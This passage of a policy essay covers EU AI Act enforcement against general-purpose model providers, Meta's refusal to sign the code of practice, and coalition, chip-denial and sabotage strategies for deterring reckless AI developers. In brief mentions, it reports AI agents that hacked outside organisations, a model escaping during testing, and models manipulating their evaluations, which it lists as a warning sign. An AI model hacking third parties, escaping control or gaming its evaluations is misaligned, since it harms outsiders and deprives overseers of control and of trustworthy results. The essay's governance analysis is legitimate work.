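The European Union has the strongest powers so far. Its AI Act set duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the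 office can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A developer with €10 million in revenue could in theory owe one and a half times its annual income. For Meta, whose revenue in 2025 was above $200 billion, the maximum would be more than $6 billion. A court might not accept a fine near the maximum for a minor breach, but the law still allows substantial fines against small developers that refuse to comply.

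### What refusing the EU's code has cost

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

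The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 other signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not listed. Unlike Meta, they may never have announced a refusal, but the effect is the same.

Companies that do not sign the EU code of practice must still obey the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they are expected to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Commission therefore withholds a benefit from companies that refuse to sign, but does not fine them for refusing.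 A signatory may withdraw at any time and would then lose the benefit too.

Meta's refusal did not visibly deter other companies. Two weeks later, some 26 companies were among the first to sign (Euronews 2025). The later list is shorter, but the difference could come from withdrawals, mergers or a change in how the Commission counts, so it is not good evidence that refusal spread. The other companies also had little reason to follow Meta, because refusing did not exempt it from the Act and signing made their own compliance easier. The episode suggests that a voluntary code can withstand an unpunished refusal when it is backed by a binding law. It is much weaker evidence about a code without that backing, such as the White House accord.

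The AI Office began using its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to two groups of companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group included developers of some of the most advanced models, which had to answer questions about safety and security. The other was more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. False or incomplete answers can lead to fines. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, contrasts these requests with the office's previously very cooperative approach.

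The EU has come closest to pressing minor refusers with its letters to the 30 companies, though it wrote to them because they had been silent, not because they had refused to sign the code. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta was one of them. It may have had good reasons to withhold the names, but in the workplace-safety data other firms improved when they could read about a named offender, which the anonymous letters do not allow.

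In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had signed the code. Signing evidently does not protect a company from investigation, nor should it, but a developer deciding whether to sign might now see less advantage in doing so. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it does not, the EU's first big case could publicly expose the limits of its powers.

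News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no fine on a model provider under the AI Act, for these incidents or anything else. Four months is too short to conclude that none will come. The Commission has enforced another law, the Digital Services Act, against large online platforms since 2023. It has reached 20 preliminary findings of breaches under that law but fined only three companies, Temu, AliExpress and X, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission says this is because its decisions have to survive in court and it wants better services, not penalties for their own sake.

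WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reports that Meta received one of these preliminary findings in December 2026 over scam advertisements. The finding was not a punishment for refusing the AI code. Mistaking it for one could help the Commission if refusal then seems likely to bring penalties, or hurt the Commission if its enforcement then looks like revenge.

### Would only the weak be punished?

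Meta, the leading Chinese developers, the United States and China are large actors. A coalition that penalised a minor developer and left them alone would seem to be protecting the privileges of the powerful. Bystanders might also think the penalty is bluster, as in one of the reputation examples.

Regulators face a temptation to start with weak actors, because fining a start-up would involve only some paperwork, while fining a large American developer could start a trade dispute with the United States. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

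Researchers and campaign groups have urged the Commission to use its powers early anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups involved, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, because only about 35 of its staff work on enforcement. A Commission official counted 34 people in the office's regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. The compliance team has only about one member for each of the more than 30 letters to uncooperative companies. If each letter became a full case, cases against minor refusers could take up the staff time the office needs for the major ones.

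Touzet's advice is right for the EU, which already has legal power over the large developers. The history of nuclear sanctions suggests a norm can survive some favouritism, but the states the United States spared were exceptions in a group that mostly complied. An AI norm that exempted the largest developers would exempt most of the activity it was meant to make safe. A coalition that also wants to penalise small refusers should at least publish the same penalties for everyone and open cases against large refusers first or at the same time.

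Middle powers, the states that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI, could try to build power over them by forming an alliance without waiting for either. Under one plan, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. Outsiders that pursued more dangerous research would face targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would respond to each step at the same time, which would make the penalties predictable and spread any retaliation across the group.

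The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Like the entry threshold in the ozone treaty, this protects the first few members from having to punish much larger states on their own. It also answers the charge of privilege, since the weaker states would impose the rule.

A small coalition may be unable to deter a superpower. Suppose that access to all foreign markets is worth 100 to the superpower, and that a coalition can withhold a share of this equal to its share of the world economy. A coalition with 20 percent of the world economy can threaten a loss of 20. If the superpower values continuing its research at 50, the coalition would need at least half the world economy to deter it.

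Some middle powers have more leverage than their GDP suggests. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their security, so they would find it very hard to join the coalition. The plan's supporters accept that even full isolation might fail against a superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence. The coalition would have a better chance early on, when superintelligence still seemed distant.

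Such a coalition might still want to penalise a small state or developer that refuses, mainly to keep its own wavering members compliant. The penalty would be easier to defend if the coalition already applied the same restrictions to the United States or China.

### If the first refusal could be catastrophic

A small AI developer's refusal may itself do serious harm, although the case for punishing a small actor as an example assumes that it does little. A developer with few customers might still build a model that its staff cannot control, or one that helps someone make a biological weapon. Punishing the developer afterwards to deter others would come too late to prevent that harm.

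A developer that could do this is not small in the sense used here, however small its business, and that changes the break-even calculation. In the opening example, the sanction cost 10 and the refuser's own harm was 1. If the refuser instead has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a disaster with a harm of 10,000, the expected harm is 20. A sanction with an even chance of stopping the refuser is then worth the full 10, even if no bystander notices. A fine that the refuser pays before carrying on prevents none of that harm. The main consideration is now whether the target gives way, which hardly affected the earlier answer.

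Writers on military strategy distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm whoever takes an action even if it succeeds, from deterrence by denial, which makes the action likely to fail. MIRI's essay *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's views and not the institute's, applies this distinction to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They suggested that the United States and China could deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks.

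The essay's author doubts that this would work. Hendrycks has given fully automated AI research as an example of the line that should trigger an attack. But progress towards that line is gradual and hard for foreign governments to observe, and very little time might remain once a project had crossed it. Sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers can return to a saved copy of the model and chips are spread over many sites. A state that expected to dominate the world might accept the delay. The author would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

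In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) also wants governments to act before a model becomes dangerous. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does itself, an unusual increase in computing power, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. Specified kinds of development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. She accepts that no government could verify this perfectly, and aims only to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the sensible choice.

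Denying chips to a refuser can partly serve both prevention and deterrence. A developer without enough chips cannot train a large model, even if it does not care about fines, and other actors can see that refusing leaves it unable to compete. But if the coalition waits until a developer refuses, the developer may already have its chips. It is safer to sell chips only to buyers that have accepted the condition and agreed to inspection. Refusers would then never get the chips, but other actors might not see any punishment. If the coalition also wanted to deter them, it would have to publicise the refusers it turned away.

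The main limit on this approach is that training a model of a given ability takes less computing power as methods improve. Trager and colleagues note that regulators would have to adjust their thresholds for this reason. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10,000 advanced chips running for a year, and compare two rates of improvement:

| Years from now | Chips needed if the number halves each year | Chips needed if it falls to a third each year |
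|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,111 |
| 4 | 625 | 123 |
| 6 | 156 | 14 |

If a refuser can get 500 chips despite the ban, from smugglers or old stock, denial works for about 4.3 years at the slower rate of decline and 2.7 years at the faster one. Stricter policing that cut the number to 250 would add one year at the slower rate and less than eight months at the faster. These rates are invented, but at any steady rate of decline, each halving of the number of chips the refuser can get adds the same amount of time.

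Licensing has the same problem. A threshold of 1,000 chips would miss the dangerous project after 3.3 years at the slower rate and 2.1 years at the faster rate. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to inspect many more ordinary businesses and universities, and might soon have more cases than they could handle.

A refuser might not need to train its own model. Running an advanced model takes much less computing power than training one, and Trager and colleagues warn that determined states could steal a model. Chip controls therefore also depend on coalition members guarding their own models, including those of developers that have complied with every other part of the agreement.

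When denial no longer works, the remaining options are much more dangerous. The middle-power plan would let members claim a right of self-defence against the most reckless research. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that states which had agreed to a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. A powerful coalition might lose little militarily by attacking a small state, but it would have to be right about what was in the data centre. Other states might respond by hiding their data centres instead of closing them. And once a few dozen chips were enough for dangerous research, there would be too many possible refusers to bomb, inspect or punish as a warning to others.
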